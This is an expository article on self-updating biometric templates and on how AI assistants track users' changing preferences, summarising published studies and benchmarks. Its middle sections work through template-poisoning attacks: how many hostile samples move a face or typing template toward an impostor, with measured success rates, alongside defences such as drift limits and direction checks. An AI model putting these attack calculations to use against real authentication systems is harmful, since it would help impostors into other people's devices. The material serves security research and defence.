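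In the line example, both ways of combining distances cause problems. In week *t*, the trait is 0.1*t* from the anchor and 0.3 from the sliding template. If the system averages these distances, it rejects the owner in week 18, although it would still have accepted her using the sliding template alone. If it takes the smaller distance, it accepts her, but also anyone who resembles her as she was at enrolment. The anchor helps only if the owner's trait changes back, as when someone shaves off a beard grown since enrolment.

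In these tests, every decision used the anchor. A system could instead keep the anchor out of the matching and use it only to measure how far the adapting template has moved. In the line example, no single update is large, but by week 30 the sliding template is 2.7 from where it began. The typing experiment didn't test anchors for this purpose, so its poor result for them doesn't show whether this would work.

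### How the evaluation changes the verdict

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about an updating system from the same data. In *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update*, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) calculated the equal error rate (EER) for one set of typing scores in three ways used in published studies. The first gives a separate figure for each session, the second averages each session with all the earlier ones, and the third pools every score into a single figure.

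If the error in four sessions is 4, 8, 12 and 16 per cent, reporting each session separately shows it quadrupling. The running average rises only from 4 to 10 per cent, because the low early errors offset the high later ones. A pooled figure would probably be near 10 per cent and would not show how the error changed over time. On the researchers' real scores, session-by-session reporting made updating look like a failure at coping with ageing, while the running average made it look fairly successful. The same one of their two test systems came out ahead under both methods.

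The order of the attempts also matters. If the owner's samples all come first, the template is already well adapted before any impostor tries to get in, but impostors who come first may corrupt it before the owner returns. Giot and colleagues consider it more realistic to randomize the order and test several proportions of impostors.

Their demonstration also lacked a version without updating, as they acknowledge. Parkinson and colleagues argue that this comparison has to come first, because every error rate from an updating system already includes the effect of updating. If the error rate stays flat over time, updating may be working well, or the trait may have hardly changed.

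### What Face ID does

Face ID, on sale since 2017, was already using a restricted form of self-update in 2019, when Orrù and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real face-verification product that did. Face ID can update its template after a successful match, or after a near miss followed by the passcode, and Apple's *Facial matching security* sets out the limits on both.

After a successful match, Face ID may use the new sample, if its quality is sufficient, for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. Because this self-update is temporary, a stranger's face added by a false match would eventually be discarded, unless further false matches kept renewing it.

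On the second route, the near miss must still pass a lower threshold, and the user must enter the passcode immediately afterwards. Face ID then takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or earlier if the user stops matching it. Apple describes no such expiry for the original enrolment data, so that data acts as a stable reference.

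The passcode route can admit a larger change because the passcode provides most of the evidence that the user is the owner, so the face only has to be plausible. In the first route, the same score has to show both that the sample belongs to the owner and that it is worth adding. If the phone on the line allowed near misses up to a distance of 2, the owner could jump by 1.5, enter her code and have her new face added at once. The lower threshold limits how different the new face can be, so after a jump of 2.5 she would have to enrol again.

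A phone with Face ID regularly requires the passcode, even when face recognition is working. According to Apple, it does so after a restart, after 48 hours without an unlock, and after six and a half days without the passcode if Face ID hasn't unlocked the phone in the past four hours. Apple doesn't say that these entries change the face template. They provide a check on identity that template drift can't distort, though a passcode proves only that someone knows it.

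### The same methods in a user model

An assistant that revises its notes after each conversation runs a similar loop, except that it interprets a message instead of measuring a distance. Suppose the notes say a user is vegetarian, and she asks for a roast chicken recipe. The assistant may assume the recipe is for guests and leave the notes unchanged. It could do the same for the next ten chicken recipes. Each request looks like an exception because the assistant interprets it using the old notes, just as the system on the line rejects every sample after the jump. If she had first asked for fish on Fridays, then for fish twice a week, the assistant might have updated the notes as her diet changed.

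A growing window corresponds to a profile that gives her whole history equal weight. If she wrote 200 formal messages as a student and has written 50 casual ones since, the assistant will keep drafting formal emails. A sliding window corresponds to a profile based on recent conversations. That follows her style better, but a conversation reveals only a few of her preferences, whereas every photograph shows the whole face. If her last five conversations were about tax, a window of five would leave out her nut allergy. For each preference, the window should therefore count only conversations in which that subject came up, and some facts should never expire merely because she hasn't repeated them. Keeping only the most typical samples, which worked so well for faces, would also be risky, since she may have mentioned the allergy only once.

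Co-update corresponds to using evidence from a separate source. If the user mentions running in chat and her calendar shows a running club session every Tuesday, the assistant has better grounds for recording a new interest than either source gives alone. The sources have to be independent, though. A saved summary adds no evidence to the chats the assistant wrote it from. Chat history and purchases may not be independent either, since a child who uses a parent's account can affect both.

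Parallel references would be a long-term profile and a recent one. If they disagree, the user's preferences may have changed, but the assistant can't tell from the disagreement whether the change will last. An anchor would be a dated copy of what the user said at the start, protected from automatic revision. If it influenced every reply, it would pull the assistant back towards tastes the user no longer has, much as the averaged anchor locked out the owner on the line. The anchor seems more useful for periodic comparison, which could reveal a large shift built up through small edits.

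An assistant could adapt Face ID's first route by keeping provisional notes. If the former vegetarian asks once for a meal plan without lentils, the assistant could leave them out of the next few plans, then delete the note unless she asks again. An explicit correction corresponds to the second route. If the assistant offers her a bean stew and she replies that she eats meat now, it can accept the whole change at once, because her statement doesn't depend on its old notes. The assistant could also ask her to confirm a change, though this would interrupt her.

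Both update errors also apply to assistants. The IUSR would be the share of passing moods and other people's requests that an assistant records as the user's own preferences, and the GUMR would be the share of the user's real changes in preference that it fails to record. In the typing experiment, the researchers could calculate both rates because they knew who had typed each sample. A test with invented users, such as *HorizonBench*, can provide similar labels, but live conversations don't come with them.

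## How a series of small updates can let an impostor in

The impostors in the typing experiment made their attempts at random, so any wrong update was an accident. Someone who keeps trying on the same device can have a much larger effect, even without meaning to. In November 2017, soon after Face ID went on sale, two brothers showed that they could both unlock the same iPhone. According to MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017), the phone rejected the second brother at first, but began to accept him after they had entered the passcode several times following failed attempts. Cult of Mac's *Siblings claim they fooled Face ID on iPhone X* quotes a sibling who said that Face ID "gradually learnt" his face, but never learnt the face of an unrelated friend who used the phone in the same way.

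These are anecdotes, but they fit Apple's description of the passcode route, in which a near miss followed by the code adds the new face. The friend's face was presumably too different to count as a near miss. The brothers did no harm, since both knew the code. In template poisoning, the hostile version, an attacker feeds a self-updating system samples that move the template toward an impostor. Every sample passes the threshold, so no single update looks wrong. Together they move the template so far that the system accepts the attacker's own face, and the attacker can then get in at any time without a disguise.

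### Counting the steps

The line from the earlier examples is enough to show how many updates this takes. The system accepts any sample within a distance *r* of its template, and after each one it moves the template a fraction α of the way toward the sample. A sample at the very edge of acceptance produces the largest step, αr. An impostor stands at distance *D*. The template doesn't have to reach the impostor, only to come within *r*, so it has to travel *D* − *r*. The number of steps is therefore

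$$N = \frac{D - r}{\alpha r}$$

With *D* = 3, *r* = 1 and α = 0.2, that is 2/0.2, or 10 steps.

A template that averages everything since enrolment is harder to move, because each new sample counts for less than the one before. If it starts from *n* enrolment samples, the *i*-th addition moves it by at most *r*/(*n* + *i*). The sum of these shrinking steps grows only logarithmically:

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \le r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

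Setting the right-hand side equal to *D* − *r* gives a minimum of *n*(e^((*D*−*r*)/*r*) − 1) samples. For ten enrolment samples and the same impostor, this is 10(e² − 1), or about 64. Adding the steps one at a time gives 68, because the logarithm slightly overstates the sum.

Both results agree with the bounds that Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for software that flags unusual network traffic. They measure movement in radii. After *i* hostile samples, a template with a fixed window of *n* samples has moved *i*/*n* radii, and one with a growing window that started with *n* samples has moved at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. A fraction of 0.2 corresponds to a fixed window of five, which needs ten hostile samples to move two radii. The growing window started with ten samples, so for a fair comparison the fixed window should also hold ten,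 and it then needs 20 hostile samples to move the same distance.

| Impostor's distance, in radii | Fixed window of 5 | Fixed window of 10 | Growing window from 10, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 64 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 191 |

The growing window gives strong protection against distant impostors and very little against near ones, such as a brother.

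The figures for fixed windows assume that the system removes a copy of the current average each time it adds a new sample. Removing the oldest sample is slightly less safe. If all five samples in the window start at 0, the attack takes seven steps instead of ten, because the samples furthest behind drop out first. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored sample most similar to the new one, which ought to preserve variety. The template still moved at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it moved faster than under simple averaging.

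### Following the owner and resisting the impostor

If the owner's trait drifts by *v* between updates, the template falls behind until the gap reaches *v*/α. Each update then moves the template by *v*, and the gap stops growing. The system keeps accepting her only if that gap is no larger than *r*, so *v* can be at most αr.

But αr is also the furthest an attacker can move the template in one update, so an attacker can move it as fast as the fastest ageing the system can follow. If a system has a radius of 1 and can follow a drift of at most 0.1 per update, it will accept an impostor at distance 3 after 20 hostile updates. Doubling α lets the system follow an owner who changes twice as fast, but it also halves the number of updates the attacker needs. A growing window resists the attack for the same reason that it eventually locked the owner out in the earlier example.

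However, the formula counts updates, not days. An owner who drifts by 0.1 a week needs only one update a week, while an attacker with the device might manage 20 in an afternoon. Capping updates at one a week would stretch the attack to 20 weeks while still letting the template follow the owner.

So far the attacker has supplied every sample. Normally the owner is using the system too, and her samples pull the template back. Let ν be the attacker's share of all the samples, and *x* the distance the template has moved. On average, each update pushes it forward by ναr and pulls it back by (1 − ν)α*x*. These balance when

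$$x = r\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected movement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the samples can move the template by about 0.11 radii at most. Moving it by two radii would take two-thirds of all samples. This protects much better than a growing window, but only if the owner's samples stay centred where they were at enrolment and the system keeps accepting them. If she is away for a fortnight, the attacker may supply all the samples.

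### Tests on faces

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, were the first to apply these bounds to biometrics. They photographed 40 people 60 times each, averaged ten images of each person into a template, and simulated each person attacking every other. With a fixed window, most attacks replaced the victim's template entirely within 10 to 20 samples. After only five samples, the chance of accepting the attacker's own face had risen from about 1 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, while the owner noticed almost no difference. After ten, it was near 50 per cent for most victims, and the system was also rejecting many owners. Attacks on a growing window needed far more samples, as the formula predicts. Starting with a template made from five images instead of ten halved the length of the attack.

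The researchers had set an update threshold so strict that no impostor in their validation images could pass it. This threshold did not prevent the attack, even though it blocked nearly all legitimate updates and left most people's templates unchanged when nobody was attacking.

The face matcher was crude even then, and it rejected several owners more than half the time before any attack began. The simulated attacker also knew everything about the system, including the stored template. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues found in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013) that the attack could still succeed with other matchers, several templates per person and a less knowledgeable attacker.

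In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) moved the test to the deep neural networks of the time. They drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from a public photo collection. The attacker had one picture of the victim but did not know the stored template. Each gallery started with ten images and grew with every accepted sample. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. The table gives the range of success rates across three networks when the attacker knew the recognition model.

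| What the system compares a new face with | After 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| An average weighted toward recent images | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| The closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

In the second row, adapting faster by giving recent images more weight made an attack several times as likely to succeed by the third sample. The third row is worse still because one bad image is enough to make the system accept a new region. On the line, a system that accepts anything within 1 of any stored sample will accept an impostor at distance 3 after only two additions, at 1 and 2.

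With a third type of matcher included, the attack's success rate by the tenth sample was above 70 per cent in every arrangement. The rate fell to around 15 per cent when the attacker did not know the model, mostly because the system never accepted the attacker's samples.

These galleries all had growing windows. The figure of 64 steps for a growing window applies to an impostor three radii away, while one at 1.5 radii needs only seven, according to the table of steps. The owners' own error rates hardly changed because the growing galleries kept all their original images, so the system accepted both the owner and the attacker. In the experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the fixed window pushed the owner out, and a person who can't unlock her phone will soon enrol again, which removes the attacker's changes.

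Lovisotto and colleagues ran their test on stored photographs rather than a real phone, and a newer recognition model might give different numbers. Later researchers have studied the problem in other traits. *LOPA*, a study of self-updating fingerprint systems, reports that poisoning cut the average acceptance rate for the rightful fingers by 42.86 per cent, so the harm there was that owners were locked out. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of biometric authentication, lists attacks on template updating among the common threats. *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning* (2024) covers attackers who get into users' voice profiles and alter them. It calls existing defences inaccurate and impractical, and proposes a trained detector instead.

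### Limiting how far the template moves

In *Adversarial biometric recognition*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence that limits how far a template can move. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a thesis by co-author Russu (2017), explains how it works. After each update, the system measures how far the template has moved over the last *k* updates. If the distance exceeds a limit, it restores the template from *k* updates ago and may alert an administrator. In Russu's example, the check caught the attack after four updates. The method assumes that honest samples move the template in different directions and largely cancel out, while the shifts from hostile samples add up.

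This limit on distance is effectively a speed limit. Suppose that on the line the system allows a movement of 0.7 over five updates. An attacker who takes full steps of 0.2 moves the template by 0.8 in four updates, and the system undoes the attack. With steps of 0.14, the attacker stays within the limit and arrives after 15 updates instead of 10. A limit of 0.5 would raise that to 20 updates, but any lower limit would not allow an owner to drift by 0.1 each time. Russu acknowledges that a slower attack could get through, and counts the extra samples it needs as a gain in security.

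A stricter safeguard limits how far the template can move in total since enrolment. *Your signature is your password* (2020), which tested handwritten signatures for unlocking phones, suggests comparing the current template with the original after every update. If the two differ too much, the system asks for further proof of identity and has the user enrol again. The original template is used only to measure this difference. The researchers did not test the idea, and their experiment with 29 people lasted only two days.

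With a limit of 1.5 on the line, an impostor at distance 3 can't get in by making more attempts, because the template would have to move by 2 to accept him. The limit also affects the owner. If she drifts by 0.1 a week and α is 0.2, her template reaches the limit after about 20 weeks and she has to re-enrol, although she has done nothing unusual. In effect, the system schedules re-enrolment by how much she has changed instead of by date. The limit keeps out only impostors who start far enough away. One at distance 2.4 would still get in, because the template has to move by only 1.4.

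### Watching for rejections of the owner

Kloft and Laskov's defence relies on a side effect of the attack. As the template moves away from the owner, the system starts to reject her. If the rejection rate rises above a set level, the system reloads an earlier safe version and temporarily stops updating. Let *q* be the highest rejection rate it tolerates. The most that an attacker can then expect to move the template is

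$$r\,\frac{\nu + q(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-q)}$$

When an attacker supplies a tenth of the samples, tolerating a 1 per cent rejection rate raises the maximum only slightly, from 0.11 radii to about 0.12.

This works for network traffic, where the operator can set aside requests known to be harmless and test the software on them. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a phone has no such set of samples known to be its owner's. A passcode entered just after a failed match is a partial substitute, since it suggests that the system rejected the right person.

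Their other objection is harder to answer. Rejections of the owner barely rose in their experiment, so this defence would have had almost nothing to detect. It suits systems with a fixed window, where the attacker displaces the owner, and attacks like the one in *LOPA*, which lock her out. It helps much less with a growing gallery, which has room for both. The owner's absence is a problem for this defence too, because the system can't reject her when she isn't trying to get in.

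### Checking whether updates point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a third defence, which ignores how far the template has moved and looks at direction. Let **c** be the centre of the owner's template and **x**ᵢ the *i*-th new sample, each a list of numbers describing a face. The difference Δᵢ = **c** − **x**ᵢ gives the direction of that update. The system compares each direction with the next by the cosine of the angle between them:

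$$\cos\theta_{i+1} = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

The cosine between two updates is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the updates (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, while (1, 0.1) and (−0.2, 1) have a cosine of about −0.1. A run of values near 1 suggests that something is pulling the template steadily toward one place.

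To find out how often legitimate updates look like that, the researchers compared the poisoning sequences with more than 1.1 million of them. They grouped the legitimate updates by what the owner's photographs had in common, and set the threshold at the point where missed attacks and false alarms were equally frequent.

| What the owner's photographs had in common | Equal error rate across three networks |
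|---|---|
| Head turned to a similar angle | 4.0–6.3% |
| Age within the same three years | 4.5–7.1% |
| Facial hair | 4.8–7.6% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 11.3–14.6% |

These rates are for single pairs of consecutive updates rather than whole attacks. The test caught more than 99 per cent of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted less than 6 per cent of the attacker's ordinary photographs. It then removed the hostile samples from the template.

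Steady movement in one direction is a good sign of poisoning because every hostile sample has to bring the template closer to one particular face. Ordinary variation, such as changes in lighting, shifts photographs in different directions from day to day. But some honest changes are also consistent. A growing beard moves a face the same way each week, and a new pair of glasses shifts every photograph to the same side of the old average. Sunglasses had an especially consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to their rarity in the images used to train the networks. On a line, where there are only two directions, an owner who drifts steadily and an attacker who approaches from that side both score exactly 1. An assistant that treated a steady change in its user's preferences as a sign of manipulation would face the same ambiguity.

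The figure for age comes from sequences that each contained photographs from one three-year span in random order, so none of them followed a person getting gradually older. Real ageing might produce more false alarms or fewer.

Even at the measured rates, most alarms would be false. At an error rate of 7 per cent, an owner whose phone updates once a day would set off an alarm about every two weeks. If one phone in 10,000 were under attack, checking them all once would produce about 700 false alarms and at most one real one. The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the test. If the system discards the update, it loses the samples that record a lasting change.

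Discarding updates would give an attacker another way to do damage. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), on software that learns from a continuous flow of data, describes attacks that raise false alarms while nothing is changing and others that block adaptation during a real change. If a phone froze its template at every alarm, an attacker could keep setting off alarms while the owner grew a beard, until the phone no longer recognised its owner. Asking for the passcode after an alarm would be safer.

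## How preferences change and how well AI assistants keep up

How readily an assistant should believe that its user's preferences have changed depends partly on how often people's preferences change. If lasting changes are rare, most apparent ones will reflect moods, one-off requests or other people's tastes, but if they are common, a cautious assistant will keep serving preferences its users have outgrown. Li and colleagues measured how often real people's preferences change so that the invented users in their test would change at a realistic rate.

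### How often preferences change

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale. In each survey they rated the same 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six again.

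In 470 cases the event had happened or was under way and the participant had given all the ratings. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. By that measure, 17.5 per cent of events changed preferences, though the figure depends heavily on the cut-off.

| Smallest move that counts | Events that moved two to five ratings | Average number of ratings moved | Average size of the move |
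|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

Even when an event met the three-point standard, fewer than half of the six preferences had moved that far. Multiplying the two figures (0.175 × 2.61/6) gives about 0.076, so roughly one linked preference in thirteen changed in this way, even though participants had picked all six as preferences the event might affect. An assistant that hears about a new job and rewrites everything it has stored about work would usually be wrong.

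The 17.5 per cent also includes some random variation. A person may rate spicy food 3 one week and 6 a fortnight later for no particular reason, and the estimate doesn't subtract the changes people would have shown without any event. The researchers could have used events that participants cancelled or delayed as a comparison, but they left them out of this calculation. The sample was also narrow, with 87 per cent of participants working in data annotation or AI training and nearly all under 40.

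Psychologists have long doubted that preferences are fixed. Li and colleagues cite Slovic's work on how people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. They also cite a 2026 study by Harry and colleagues in which, in some settings, a user's temporary state mattered more than stable differences between users. Two ratings from the same person can therefore differ even when both are honest and nothing lasting has happened in between.

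The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that people also underestimate how much their tastes will change, an error they call projection bias. Someone who rates crowded parties 6 today and will rate them 2 in three months might forecast a 5. The survey participants predicted their own later ratings every time, so the data allow a direct test. If projection bias is at work, the forecasts should follow a flatter line than the ratings people went on to give. Projection bias would also make "Will you still want this next year?" a poor question for an assistant to ask. "Do you still want this?" requires no forecast, but the assistant has to ask it again later.

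*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million social media events to trace how each user's engagement with a topic rose or fell over 30 days. Of 1,554 sustained patterns, 77 per cent were reinforced, meaning that the user kept coming back to the topic. Another 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent were emerging interests, and 1 per cent were short bursts.

These shares are a rough guide at best. To protect privacy, the underlying data set pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and resamples them into artificial users. Pooling can hide one person's sudden change among nine steady histories, or make a mixture of people look like one person changing. Excluding patterns that were not sustained probably also removed many passing interests. Engagement measures attention, which depends on what the platform shows, so a person may stop watching baking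 videos because the feed stopped offering them.

### A test with the outdated answer among the choices

*HorizonBench* contains 4,245 questions about 360 invented users, each with six months of conversation, about as much text as a 400-page book. Life events occasionally change some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't say what she now prefers, though later conversations may reflect the new preference. For each question, the model must pick the best of five replies to a new request. All five suit the request and differ in a single attribute, such as whether they offer a story or a plan. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies matches the old preference.

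Li and colleagues first gave the questions to five models without the conversation history and kept only those that all five got wrong, which were fewer than one in ten. This removed questions that a model could answer by picking whichever reply sounded best, but it also made it quite possible to score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When they kept questions that only three of the five had missed, average accuracy on one part of the test was 38.9 per cent instead of 27.0.

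They tested 25 models: eight from OpenAI, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the o-series reasoning models; nine of Google's Gemini models, from 2.0 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Pro; and eight of Anthropic's Claude models, from 3.5 Haiku to Opus 4.5.

| Model | All questions | Preference unchanged | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
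| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Every model did worse on changed preferences, and each chose the outdated reply in more than 25 per cent of its wrong answers, the share expected if mistakes were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. The average was 29.2 per cent.

Neither effect is large, and the second varies between question sets. Three language models wrote the conversations. On the questions that OpenAI's o3 wrote, 38.2 per cent of wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on the other two sets, where the rate was about what chance would give. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points in all three sets. But the tested models also did badly when preferences had not changed,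 so the low scores in the main test don't by themselves show that updating is the problem.

### Forgetting or failing to update

A model may give an outdated reply because it lost track of the newer evidence, or because it had that evidence and drew no conclusion from it. Li and colleagues tried to separate these failures by changing the history they gave the model.

One control used shorter histories and tested each preference within 14 days of its last mention. Average accuracy rose from 28.9 to 31.4 per cent on unchanged preferences but stayed almost the same on changed ones, going from 26.0 to 25.7 per cent. If forgetting were the whole problem, accuracy should have risen on every kind of question. The two conditions used different questions, though, so small differences mean little.

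A stronger control used 200 questions about changed preferences and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. From each history, the researchers kept only the conversations showing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any showing the new preference. This shortened the typical history to about 5,300 tokens (word fragments), compared with an average of 163,000 in the full test. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states her new preference outright.

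| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant didn't help, so the models weren't failing because the evidence was buried in a long history. Stating the change helped a good deal, so the models had been failing to work it out for themselves. A paraphrase that avoided the exact word for the new preference worked almost as well, which suggests that the models weren't just matching words.

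This explains only part of the difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra still answered half the questions wrong after the user had told it the answer. Some of the remaining errors may come from judging the replies. When the two models read one reply at a time and named the preference it was meant to suit, their answers matched the test's label about 82 per cent of the time.

People could usually infer the change. When shown the old preference and the user's messages about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference on 86.7 per cent of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the old preference or compare full replies.

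The annotators also knew that the event was supposed to matter. In the test, 59 per cent of questions concern a changed preference, whereas in the human study most events left most preferences roughly unchanged. A model could learn to do well on *HorizonBench* by predicting change after every life event, and it would then make many unnecessary changes to real users' records. The restaurant owner wanted step-by-step plans after her fire and award because a language model wrote her that way, but another owner might have wanted more comfort after a fire.

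### Memory tools

Stored notes and search results did little to help models notice changes. In Li and colleagues' test, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, less than the 22.1 per cent expected from picking the same number of turns at random. Life events such as a fire, or the cyclist's injury in the earlier example, have few words in common with the question. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell by 9.9 points when keyword search replaced the full history.

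Taking notes didn't solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes, with instructions to record any changed preference and why it changed. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent when working from these notes, lower than when they read the conversations directly. If a model misses a change while writing the notes, it has no evidence from which to identify that change later.

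Jiang and colleagues found a case where notes did help. They asked questions after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, had expired. GPT-5.5 scored about 80 per cent working from a profile it had rewritten as the user's history grew, and 73 per cent when given the whole history. With Mem0, a product that stores short dated facts and retrieves the closest ones, it scored only 57 per cent and relied on the expired interest in about half its answers.

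The tests differ in what the model has to do. When an interest has expired, the model only has to stop using it, and rewriting the profile may help by removing old entries. At each update, the profile lost or reworded about 14 per cent of its lines. In HorizonBench, the model has to identify a new preference that the user may never have put into words, and removing the old one doesn't supply it. Rewriting also loses facts. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, only 63 per cent of the facts survived in any form to the final profile, compared with about 91 per cent with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

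Memory makes less difference when an assistant has to act as well as answer. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 invented users whose preferences appear, lapse or shift between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the models tested without extended reasoning, completed 45.6 per cent of tasks with the full history and between 42 and 43 per cent with either of two memory systems. It succeeded on all four attempts for only 26.7 per cent of tasks. These scores also depend on the model's skill with tools, so they don't show how many failures came from missing a change in preferences.

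### What people want when a preference is in doubt

A real assistant can ask the user a question instead of committing to an answer, as a multiple-choice test requires. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an assistant to ask. They sort preferences into three states. For example, a user's stated preference for savoury food is established while nothing contradicts it. It becomes uncertain when she mentions exploring the local bakeries, and revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

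The researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages, with three people judging each one, and asked which kind of response they preferred.

| Response | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
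| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators agreed strongly about settled preferences, but for the others they agreed on little except that the assistant shouldn't carry on as before. Surprisingly, when newer evidence had overtaken a preference (last column), they wanted the assistant to simply adjust in only about a quarter of their choices. Most of their choices favored some form of asking, checking or keeping options open. This may overstate how much checking people would put up with, because the annotators were judging other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions themselves, day after day.

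Dey and colleagues then tested eight models on 25,006 conversational turns from 250 invented users. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four smaller open ones. Each model chose among four ready-made replies, two of which used an acceptable kind of response, and also wrote a reply of its own.

| State of the preference | Chose an acceptable reply | Wrote an acceptable reply | Own reply mainly acted on the stored preference |
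|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 59% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 52% |

So the models recognised a suitable response much more often than they produced one. The raw scores somewhat overstate the gap, because guessing would be right half the time. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't recognise the suitable response, a score of 82.4 per cent means they recognised it about 65 per cent of the time, which is still far above 36.9 per cent.

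The old preference was the main basis of the models' own replies in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and state. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 with revised preferences. The scoring is a little severe because it counts only the dominant approach, so a reply that recommends the usual savoury snack and then asks whether the user would like something sweet may count as acting on the old preference.

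The models struggled to choose an approach, but when told which one to take, they carried it out on 95 per cent of turns. Showing them examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, so the models had become more cautious in general without getting better at telling when caution was needed.

In four of the open models, the researchers could read the state of the preference from the model's internal activity with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They could also predict which approach the model was about to take, but the two signals were almost unrelated. The models carried information about whether a preference was in doubt, but it seems to have had little influence on what they wrote. Training that rewarded a closer match between the two signals produced acceptable replies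 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for ordinary training on the same task. The share of replies that simulated users accepted rose less, from 43.5 to 48.0 per cent.

### CORE: deciding whether to update

A more direct remedy is to make the system decide, message by message, whether its record should change at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, built a method of this kind, which they named CORE. It divides the user model into slots such as diet, budget or length of answer. For each slot it keeps a probability for every possible value, including "unknown". A new message then goes through five steps:

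1. CORE scores how strongly the message alone supports each value. One extra option stands for "this message has nothing to do with the slot".
2. From these scores it works out how relevant the message is, how ambiguous it is, and how far it conflicts with the current belief.
3. It chooses one of three actions. *Commit* lets the evidence change the belief. *Defer* leaves the belief alone because the evidence is relevant but unclear. *Ignore* is for messages that are irrelevant or plainly temporary, such as a request on behalf of guests.
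4. If it commits, it sets a gate, *g*, between 0 and 1, which controls how far the belief moves.
5. It then either replies or asks the user for clarification.

The measures in the second step have exact definitions. The scores turn into probabilities, with *p*(∅) as the probability that the message has nothing to do with the slot. Let *p*₊ be the probabilities of the real values once that option is gone, and *n* the number of values:

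$$\text{relevance} = 1 - p(\varnothing), \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{H(p_+)}{\log n}, \qquad \text{conflict} = \text{relevance} \times D_{JS}(p_+ \,\|\, b_{t-1})$$

*H* is entropy, which is highest when the evidence supports every value equally. *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, here the new evidence and the old belief *b*ₜ₋₁. When CORE commits, it changes the belief in each value *v* by the rule

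$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\, e^{\,g\,\Delta(v)}$$

where Δ(*v*) is the score from the first step. A gate of 0 leaves everything as it was.

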